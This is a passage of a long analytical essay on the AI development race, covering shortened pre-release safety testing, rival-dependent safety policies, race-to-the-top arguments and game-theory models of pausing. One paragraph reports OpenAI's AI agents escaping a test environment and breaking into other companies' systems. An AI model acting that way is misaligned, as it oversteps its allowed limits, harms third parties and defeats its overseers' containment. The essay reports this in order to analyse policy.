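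None of this proves that a developer cannot slow down alone. A company can easily say that it would slow down if the others did, and saying so shifts the blame to them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed out that technology companies often call for rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. An audit that applied to every developer would not have put OpenAI at a disadvantage, so competitive pressure among those developers does not explain the lobbying very well. Employees are more believable than the companies on this point, since many of them own shares that a slowdown might make less valuable.

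OpenAI has also shown that a developer can pause briefly. In July 2026 it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported. By early September the company had released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap. The claim that a developer "cannot slow down alone" is therefore too strong as worded, although one short pause after an accident does not show that OpenAI could sustain a long one.

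Governments use the same argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". His prediction about China may be wrong, and because the trap depends on what each side expects of the other, a mistaken prediction can start it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke the race it is meant to win.

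### Shorter safety testing

If the race makes developers less careful, it should show in how they test their models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, which covers the same report, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with later models. One tester called this reckless. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, as Outsource Accelerator reported.

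The companies' own documents partly confirm the story. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the Substack author miclchen used an AI model to collect the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed, then spot-checked the results. The testers below include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do by themselves, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

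| Model | Released | Time for outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 2.5 months (inferred from dates) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days (METR) |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days (METR) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 15 days to 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks (METR) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days (AISI) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days (AISI) |
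| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) |

Most of these periods are well below the 20 working days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. Another tester, Apollo Research, decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. But the periods have not shortened steadily. Testers had one week with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with the later GPT-5. The six months for GPT-4 are hard to verify, because OpenAI disclosed when it began recruiting testers but not how long they had access. The list also omits models for which nobody published a figure, and it doesn't cover the time the companies' own staff spent on tests.

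Competition is a likely cause of the short testing periods, but there are others. Developers now release models more often, and a small update may need less testing than a new system. OpenAI has automated many of its tests, partly for this reason. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers complained that they were getting days instead of weeks, but also that large tests took too much computing power and that several of them had to share one connection with a usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A developer with no competitors could treat testers the same way.

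Better evidence would be a comparison showing that testing periods are shorter when a rival is about to release a model than when no rival release is imminent. Nobody seems to have published one, although the dates in miclchen's list would be a start.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

In two cases, developers have written safety rules that take their rivals' conduct into account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as help with biological weapons. It says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably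 than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival.

A conditional rule could lead developers to keep lowering their safeguards. If one developer lowers its safeguards and the next goes almost as low, the first has a reason to go lower still. But such a rule can also discourage developers from lowering their safeguards in the first place, as the threat from Skyrms' trigger player does. OpenAI's clause could work like that if its rivals cared about its safeguards and believed the threat. A rival that only wants customers might be glad to see OpenAI's standards fall. The clause shows that OpenAI foresaw the pressure, but not that it ever gave way to it.

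Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. The company dropped that commitment in the February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, citing a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

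This argument assumes that the rivals are less careful, which the two-team example did not. Suppose, in the same model with µ = 1, that a careful team has a safety level of 0.8 and a reckless one 0.2. If the careful team raises its level to 0.9, it wins even less often, and the chance of disaster rises from about 75% to 77%. When both teams are equally careful, a small safety improvement by either always lowers the risk. Anthropic's case against pausing alone therefore depends on whether it is right that its competitors are less careful, and each competitor may believe the same about Anthropic.

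Anthropic also admits that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It changed the rule before the rule had forced it to stop, so the change is evidence of pressure it expected. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI point out that the company did not lower any protection already in place. They also point out that a footnote in earlier versions of the policy would have let it relax its rules if rivals did not have similar ones, so the old promise was weaker than many people had thought. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

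Anthropic (2026) attributes the change not only to rivalry but also to an anti-regulatory political climate and the difficulty of telling when a model has become dangerous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that does not prove that they would help someone make a weapon, and slower laboratory studies finish only after stronger models have come out. Some of the planned safeguards may also be impossible for any company to implement alone. Protection against the most capable state hackers, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies, even for a developer without competitors. A critic could add that dropping an expensive promise before the company has to keep it also benefits the owners, whatever rivals do.

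The new policy contains a promise that could help tell these explanations apart. If Anthropic builds a model that can do or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to the leader's behavior in the model of the race when everyone's capability is public, where the leader takes more care when its lead is larger. If Anthropic has such a lead and continues without making that case, it will not be able to blame pressure from rivals for its decision.

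## The view that competition should be kept and steered

If careful developers cannot drop out of the race, they might still be able to change what it rewards. Amodei hopes that competition for staff and customers will lead developers to copy one another's precautions. Others want democracies to stay well ahead of China, so that they can be careful without falling behind. Some investors and economists want as many competitors as possible, because they worry less about haste than about a single company or government holding all the power.

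### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that hiring can spread good practices between AI companies. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that rivals can adopt any safety method a company publishes. He stresses that he does not mean companies should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

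Competition for staff could lead even companies that care only about money to adopt safety practices. Suppose two developers compete for the same engineers, and a safety practice costs $50 million a year. A developer that adopts it alone attracts staff worth $80 million from the other, for a net gain of $30 million. If the rival already has the practice, adopting it still costs $50 million but keeps staff worth $80 million from leaving. Each developer therefore adopts the practice whatever the other does, and both end up $50 million poorer with the same staff as before. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma for the companies, but everyone else benefits from the practice. If it cost $500 million, neither would adopt it, however much danger it removed for outsiders.

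Practices that take time can easily cost that much. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a delay that reduced one month's sales by a tenth would have cost over $500 million. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a commentator who points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that period.

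### Which practices have spread

The clearest recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside a company with much the same access as its employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised in September 2026 to take in such evaluators and that OpenAI followed almost at once. In a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and wrote "we will do the same". By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord was recommending similar steps to the whole industry.

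OpenAI moved too fast for recruits to have had much influence, since hardly anyone had had time to turn the company down over evaluators. Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing as a main topic for weeks, so he may have been ready to agree anyway. This is good evidence that one company's public promise can lead another to make one, but weak evidence that pressure from recruits is the cause. The promise may also be weaker than it sounds. Amodei compares the evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replies that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

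Written safety policies spread earlier. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their own within eight months, though governments were also asking for such policies at the time. The strictest promises have not lasted as well, as Anthropic's dropped commitment to stop and OpenAI's clause about its rivals show. Outside testers often get only a few days to test a model.

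So far, developers have copied practices that took little time and weakened some that might delay them a lot, as the example of the two developers would lead us to expect. But these are only a handful of cases, and commercial pressure was not the only reason for the changes. Slowdowns would be much harder to spread. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until developers share safety standards. If one developer slowed down and its rivals followed without a government order, that would be strong evidence for the race to the top. OpenAI's pause in the summer followed an accident at the company, not a rival's example.

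Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, at many points for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but writes that at other times it doesn't. He likes the recruiting mechanism, but cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise X whether or not it affected their decision, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

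### The price of setting an example from the front

Amodei concedes a tension in his strategy. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz, who is more critical, thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and to the top at once, and so encourages its rivals to do both. If the safety practices at the "top" are still far from good enough, as he believes, the improvement in safety does not justify the acceleration.

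Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race gives a rough idea of how much risk a new competitor adds. In the two-team example that ended with a 50% chance of disaster, a third team with the same enmity raises the chance to 67%. To bring it back to 50%, the newcomer's good example would have to reduce all three teams' enmity by a third. The model leaves out the rewards for safety that Amodei relies on, so founding Anthropic may well have had a better effect than this. Even so, a company that joins a race to improve it first has to offset the risk it adds by joining.

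Amodei adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to push for first place. To justify leading, Amodei relies on the further argument that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead of China to use part of its lead to work on safety.

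Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, starts by arguing that models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. Developers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods, so an advantage in chips leads to an advantage in methods too. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

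Yet in May Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months", and it blames two workarounds for the lead not being larger. Chinese developers smuggle in American chips or use them through data centres abroad. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese developers also train their models on the outputs of American models, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic thinks that if the United States and its allies stopped both, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

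That forecast depends heavily on stopping the copying. If Chinese developers can stay within months of the leaders with far fewer chips, a larger advantage in chips may not lengthen the lead by much. The AI critic Gary Marcus argues that China has all but caught up, and that this kind of AI never offered much technical protection against imitators. Anthropic could answer that distillation needs chips, so tighter controls would also make copying harder.

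Anthropic expects a lead to give democracies time to set the rules for AI and more influence in negotiations with China. A lead would also keep the strongest systems with developers that take more care. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. American government testers found that, under a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model from that year complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A lead would do less for people inside China, where the government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance and may not need the best models to expand both.

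A lead also matters to those who want to slow down. In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow by only as much time as they are ahead, so a three-month lead would allow three months of extra safety work and an 18-month lead would allow 18. But a single company can't use a national lead this way. If Anthropic paused alone for six months, OpenAI and Google would probably overtake it before any Chinese developer did. Anthropic warns that a close race with China would press companies to release models without prudent safety measures, but the American companies already put that pressure on one another. A lead over China would therefore make them more careful only if something else, such as a common rule, restrained them at home.

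### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he objects that Amodei asserts the value of a lead more than he shows it. Amodei's September essay said that if China led in AI, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard answers that drones also require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI at work in more factories and hospitals. He wants to know which capability a country leads in, whether the other side can counter it, whether it works at scale and whether it will outlast the next model release.

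The best reply to Bauschard's essay is in Anthropic's paper, which came out four months earlier. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. Because an American company built it, the makers of the Firefox browser got early access, and in one month they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as they usually do. Bauschard himself gives a similar example of an advantage that would matter. The Firefox case also partly answers his worry about how long a lead lasts, because bugs stay fixed after the lead has gone. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front of the competition, but it also lists adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability.

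The example supports a short lead better than a long one, because Firefox needed only about a month for repairs. Hospitals and power stations take longer to update their software, so a year's lead might protect them better, but their need for more time does little to justify using the lead to set the world's rules.

Bauschard's other objection is harder to answer. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Anthropic expects an overwhelming advantage to deter aggression. Both predictions could be right, because a growing lead may provoke an attack before it is large enough to deter one.

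He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey whichever state builds it. Amodei can consistently worry about both outcomes, because he does not know which will happen. But the more likely a hurried developer is to lose control of its AI, the less its country gains by being first.

Other critics distrust how companies use the argument. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, accepts that the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, but says it is misleading to treat nations as if they were in the same fight. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that talk of an arms race brings American companies government support and makes any call for accountability seem harmful to the country. This is a fair warning about companies' motives,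 although Anthropic has also asked for laws that would bind it.

### The market case

Defenders of open competition are at least as suspicious of the leading companies. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 7,000-word essay attacking "doomers" (Gordon, 2023, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*). He argued that large companies, start-ups and open-source developers should all be free to build as fast as they can, but he did not want the large companies to use fears about AI to obtain a government-protected cartel. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported a similar charge from critics, who said that a slowdown could entrench the leaders.

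The case has three parts, the simplest being that competition lowers prices. The shrinking margins that make delay expensive for developers also mean cheaper AI for their customers. Andreessen argued that the owners of a new technology earn the most by selling it to as many people as possible, so they have a reason to make it cheap even without much altruism.

Competition also spreads power. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode from July, Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz discusses what would happen if a handful of developers came to dominate AI. He considers open-source AI critical for security, innovation and competition. Such models are usually open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model and anyone with suitable computers can run it. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face,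 likewise argues for competition over consolidation in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026).

The economist Tyler Cowen worries more about governments. In a March 2026 column, whose closing passage appears in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he writes that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI becomes "the bad guy itself". He includes the American government in this warning. He recommends capitalism and fast technological progress, prudent military procurement, and some of the anti-war movement's suspicion of the state. He admits that these ideas are "not entirely consistent".

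Finally, competition can expose faults. Companies have a strong incentive to publicise their rivals' failures, customers can stop using a product that works badly, and outside researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking permission. These pressures work better against wrong answers than against the risk of catastrophe, which customers have little reason to pay to reduce.

High share prices are also poor evidence that AI is safe. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen has challenged people who fear AI to make predictions on which someone could invest. Yglesias answers that the investment advice he has heard from them was mostly to buy, including shares in Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes deadly, so until then they would make the same bets as the optimists.

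The market case is weakest when being first brings a very large reward. The University of Chicago describes a model in which each company divides its resources between speed and safety. As more companies enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, and harmful outcomes become more likely. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, accepts that competition often benefits consumers but says it can also reward cutting corners in such a race. Horowitz thinks the AI market is still in its earliest stages. If that means latecomers can still do well, being first is worth less and the pressure to cut corners is weaker.

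Spreading power is also dangerous because, as Anthropic points out, users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. If each group that holds a dangerous system has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 1% with ten holders and about 63% with 1,000. Supporters of the market can reply that the other holders would also have good AI to protect themselves. That is plausible for software, where defenders can fix weaknesses quickly, but less so for a pandemic, where one attacker could do great harm before anyone had a vaccine.

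In another episode, *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Diamandis and colleagues, 2026), Horowitz recalls telling a Biden administration official that regulating AI means regulating mathematics. The comparison does not prove much, because governments regulate bridges without restricting the mathematics engineers use to design them.

### One leader or many equals

These defences all assume that some rivals would carry on if others stopped. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and the subtitle of Cowen's column in The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* reads that it is tempting to put brakes on AI but "our enemies won't". Each defence also serves the interests of many of the people who make it. Anthropic, a leader in AI, would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors, and Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups. Nvidia sells chips to developers, whom its chief executive advised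 to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them.

The case for a democratic lead conflicts with the market case because it requires a large gap between competitors, while the market case favors many equals. In a June post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard offers a rule for anyone who wants to slow down AI that improves itself. The developer with the best model would have to stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard would rather open the technology to as many people as possible than slow it down, but either policy would shrink the gap that Anthropic wants to widen.

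One way to combine the two is to have many equal competitors within America and an American lead over China. The industry group NetChoice argues along these lines that economic freedom is the country's greatest advantage over a state-directed rival. The AI Now Institute, which usually disagrees with the industry, adds that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive. However, open-weight models make a national lead harder to keep because they cross borders. Anthropic wants to restrict China's access to American models, but a developer cannot restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Horowitz draws the opposite lesson and blames American secrecy for letting China's open models spread through American companies and universities, according to *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a summary of an older episode by his firm, a16z.

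The race to the top depends on developers competing for the same staff. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this, but the mechanism applies much less to Chinese developers, since few engineers choose between a job at Anthropic and one at DeepSeek. Published safety methods can still reach China, but the pressure to adopt them would have to come from something other than competition with Anthropic for recruits.

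## Is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt?

Much of the disagreement about the race is over whether a developer would stop if it knew that its rivals would stop too, as it would in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

People who say that nobody can stop racing usually have the Prisoner's Dilemma in mind. Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could easily break out and seize a decisive advantage. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country can build those without using them. Those who fear superintelligence think building it is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". In August 2026, a philosophy teacher answered both with a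 short calculation in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong.

### The threshold

Two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligence or pause. The winner takes W from the loser. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The winner has probability p of losing control of its AI, a disaster in which each side loses D. If neither builds, both get 0.

A side that builds while its rival pauses gets W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so it expects (1 − p)W − pD. If that is more than 0, building beats a mutual pause and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is less than 0, the game is a Stag Hunt. The game changes from one to the other at p = W ÷ (W + D).

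Ash's 50% threshold is therefore right for someone who thinks disaster is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad (W = 1 and D = 9), and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows one side's payoffs for W = 1 and D = 9.

| What the two sides do | Payoff | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds, the rival pauses** | (1 − p)W − pD | 0.50 | −1.00 |
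| **Both build** | −pD | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| **It pauses, the rival builds** | −(1 − p)W − pD | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. At 20%, each side should do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival pauses, pausing yields 0 and building yields −1.00. If the rival builds, building yields −1.80 and pausing yields −2.60.

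Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so the post concludes that cooperation should be possible by the developers' own estimates. Whether it is possible also depends on how much they value winning. One commenter pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, so W could be enormous for that person.

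*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes the same switch. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most work. The model assumes that somebody will build AGI and that two countries choose only whether to develop it at a steady pace or to accelerate, so the choice is closer to pacing than to pausing. Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, it gains the country 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4 on average. If the expected harm to each country from the added danger is below 2.4, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is above 2.4, steady development by both is an equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race a trust dilemma, another name for a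 Stag Hunt.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared cost in the same example is only 1, so a country gains a net 1.4 by accelerating. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will still keep to the steady pace if doing so earns it at least about 0.16 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the steady pace has to earn it at least 1.4 more. An agreement that relies on interim profits therefore gets weaker as AGI gets closer. It is also unclear why the steady pace would earn more, unless customers pay well for reliability.

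### How much trust a pause needs

In a Stag Hunt, each side still has to estimate how likely the other is to pause. Building improves a side's prospects in the contest by (1 − p)W whatever the rival does. If the rival is also building, this adds no danger, because somebody's system will arrive anyway. If the rival is pausing, building creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, which lowers the builder's expected payoff by pD. Pausing is therefore better only if the probability that the rival will pause is greater than (1 − p)W / (pD).

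At p = 20%, that comes to 0.8 ÷ 1.8, or about 44%. At p = 12%, it is 0.88 ÷ 1.08, or about 81%, so a one-in-five suspicion that the other side is cheating would be enough to restart the race. Just above the threshold of 10%, each side has to be almost certain that the other is cooperating. The post is right that two sides who are sure of each other need no enforcement, but hardly any real rivals could be that sure when the danger is only a little above the threshold.

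The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, and the post uses this to argue against Ash, who stressed how "screwed" the losing side would be. Ash's worry therefore cannot turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can still prevent cooperation because it raises the trust required. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, as it might be for someone who expects a rival government to misuse AI, the required trust rises from 44% to 62% at p = 20%, and from 81% to 90% at p = 12%.

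### Optimists, extra players and second systems

The calculation assumes that both sides agree about the danger. Suppose A puts it at 20% and B at 5%. B expects 0.50 from building alone, so B will build even if it is sure A will pause. A can work this out, and would rather build too (−1.80) than be left behind (−2.60). B's lower estimate is therefore enough to break the agreement, even if A sincerely intended to pause.

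But B also loses from this, because by its own estimate a mutual race is worth −0.45 and a mutual pause 0. B therefore has reason to want a common rule with a penalty, even though it would break a mere promise to pause. If building carried a penalty of more than 0.50, B would no longer gain by building while A pauses. When the two sides disagree about the danger, enforcing an agreement matters more than persuasion, unless persuasion moves the optimist past the threshold.

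More developers make both problems worse. In a five-developer game with the same payoffs and an equal chance of winning for everyone who builds, pausing at p = 20% is the better choice only if each of the other four is at least 80% likely to pause, assuming that they decide independently. At p = 12%, each must be at least 95% likely to pause. A larger group is also more likely to include an optimist, meaning a developer who puts the danger below the threshold. If each developer has a 10% chance of being an optimist, the chance of at least one is 19% among two developers and 41% among five.

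Assuming a single winner, by contrast, may overstate the threshold. If the market is as open to latecomers as Horowitz suggests, W is smaller. Halving W lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%, which makes an agreement easier to reach, at least between companies.

The post also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If each system carries its own 20% risk, two carry a combined risk of 36%, and a mutual race is worth −3.24. Pausing while the rival builds is worth −2.60, so a side should pause even if it is certain that the other will not. With these payoffs, this holds whenever the risk per system is above about 11%. In the post's comments, the teacher agrees that relaxing the assumption can make pausing the only equilibrium.

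*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams cannot drop out and can choose only how careful to be. In the two-team example where the chance of disaster was 50%, that chance rises to 75% if the winner's and the loser's precautions count equally. Each team then gets only half the benefit of its own care, while cutting corners improves its chance of winning by as much as before. The danger from a second system is therefore a good reason to stay out of a race, but it also makes the teams that do race more reckless.

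### A race in which developers can respond

In most of these games each side decides once. Real developers watch one another and change course, and the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh built a model of this in September 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two companies care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. The model works as follows:

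1. Each company develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its development so far.
2. A safety threshold marks the capability that safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1, so a company that races will eventually pass it.
3. While the more capable company is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both companies' profits for good.
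4. A company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

The danger depends on whichever company is ahead, but a disaster would ruin both. If existing systems are already above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause and ends only when safety research has caught up.

Suppose that a year of racing raises a company's own profits by 40% and lowers its rival's by 20%, that the threshold rises at half of racing speed, and that the danger is the same however far above the threshold the leader is. If both companies race instead of keeping level with the threshold, each gains an extra half-year's worth of capability per year. That makes their profits grow about 10 percentage points a year faster (half of 40 minus 20). What happens depends on how this compares with the danger:

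- If the danger is below 10% a year, the companies race. Racing is worth more to them than pacing, and either can secure at least that much by racing alone.
- If it is between 10% and 20% a year, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies prefer pacing, but each will race if the other always does.
- If it is above 20% a year, pacing is still an equilibrium and racing no longer is. A leader that slows down gives up half of its own 40% growth, or 20 points a year, and it now gains more than that in safety even against a rival that never slows.

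The middle range is a Stag Hunt. When only racing is possible, the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the companies are better off racing than they would be if both kept to a safe pace, while everyone else is worse off. A disaster in this model costs a company only its future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted society's losses. Trust between the companies would not help in the racing-only case, but making them pay for the hazard they impose on others would.

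Faster safety research also helps. If the threshold rises at three-quarters of racing speed, the two cutoffs drop from 10% and 20% to 5% and 10%. Companies that keep pace with safety then give up less growth, so pacing is worthwhile at a lower level of danger.

To begin pacing, a company that is ahead has to wait while its rival catches up. In one of the paper's examples, where racing and pacing are both possible, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is unusually small because the danger in that example is just below the level at which slowing down alone would be worthwhile, but it shows that trying and failing to lead a rival into pacing need not be ruinous. The leader also has to stop early enough. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long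 that both companies prefer to keep racing, even if they would have paced had they started sooner.

### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

In the basic model, each company immediately sees what the other is doing. Real developers finish AI systems and use them internally before the public hears of them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profits and create danger.

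A company can now break an agreement and race in secret until its first faster model comes out. If the threshold rises at half of racing speed, a delay of eight months lets the company build a lead of four months of racing. The rival will race in response, but the cheating company keeps its lead until disaster strikes, so a longer delay makes cheating more attractive.

How long a delay an agreement can survive depends on the danger. In the example above, if companies discount future profits at 25% a year, pacing can survive a delay of up to about eight months when the danger is 11% a year, and about four years when it is 15%. Pacing can survive any delay when the danger is above 20%, but fails even with a very short one when it is below 10%. The months and years come from made-up growth rates, so they are a poor guide to real companies, but it is plausible that secrecy does the most harm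 when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Amodei, who compares such evaluators to bank regulators, wants them to protect the public, but they would also reassure a company's competitors.

### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the much gloomier conclusion that a race can continue however terrible the disaster would be. In its model, two countries are close to AGI, and the first to deploy it pays a cost. If the system is safe, that country wins a prize and the other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster.

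Suppose the prize is worth 2, deployment costs 1, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that brings a loss of 9. The country that deploys expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 9 − 1 = −1.2. A country that waits while the other deploys expects −0.2 × 9 = −1.8, so it would rather go first, even at an expected loss. If the loss from disaster were 90, the payoffs would be −17.4 and −18, and going first would still be better by 0.6, because the expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases and cancels out.

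Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss. The region grows as the disaster gets worse. It runs from 1.25 to 3.5 when the disaster cost is 9, and from 1.25 to 23.75 when the cost is 90. Nuclear deterrence differs because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive, whereas a country that holds back its AI still suffers any disaster its rival's AI causes.

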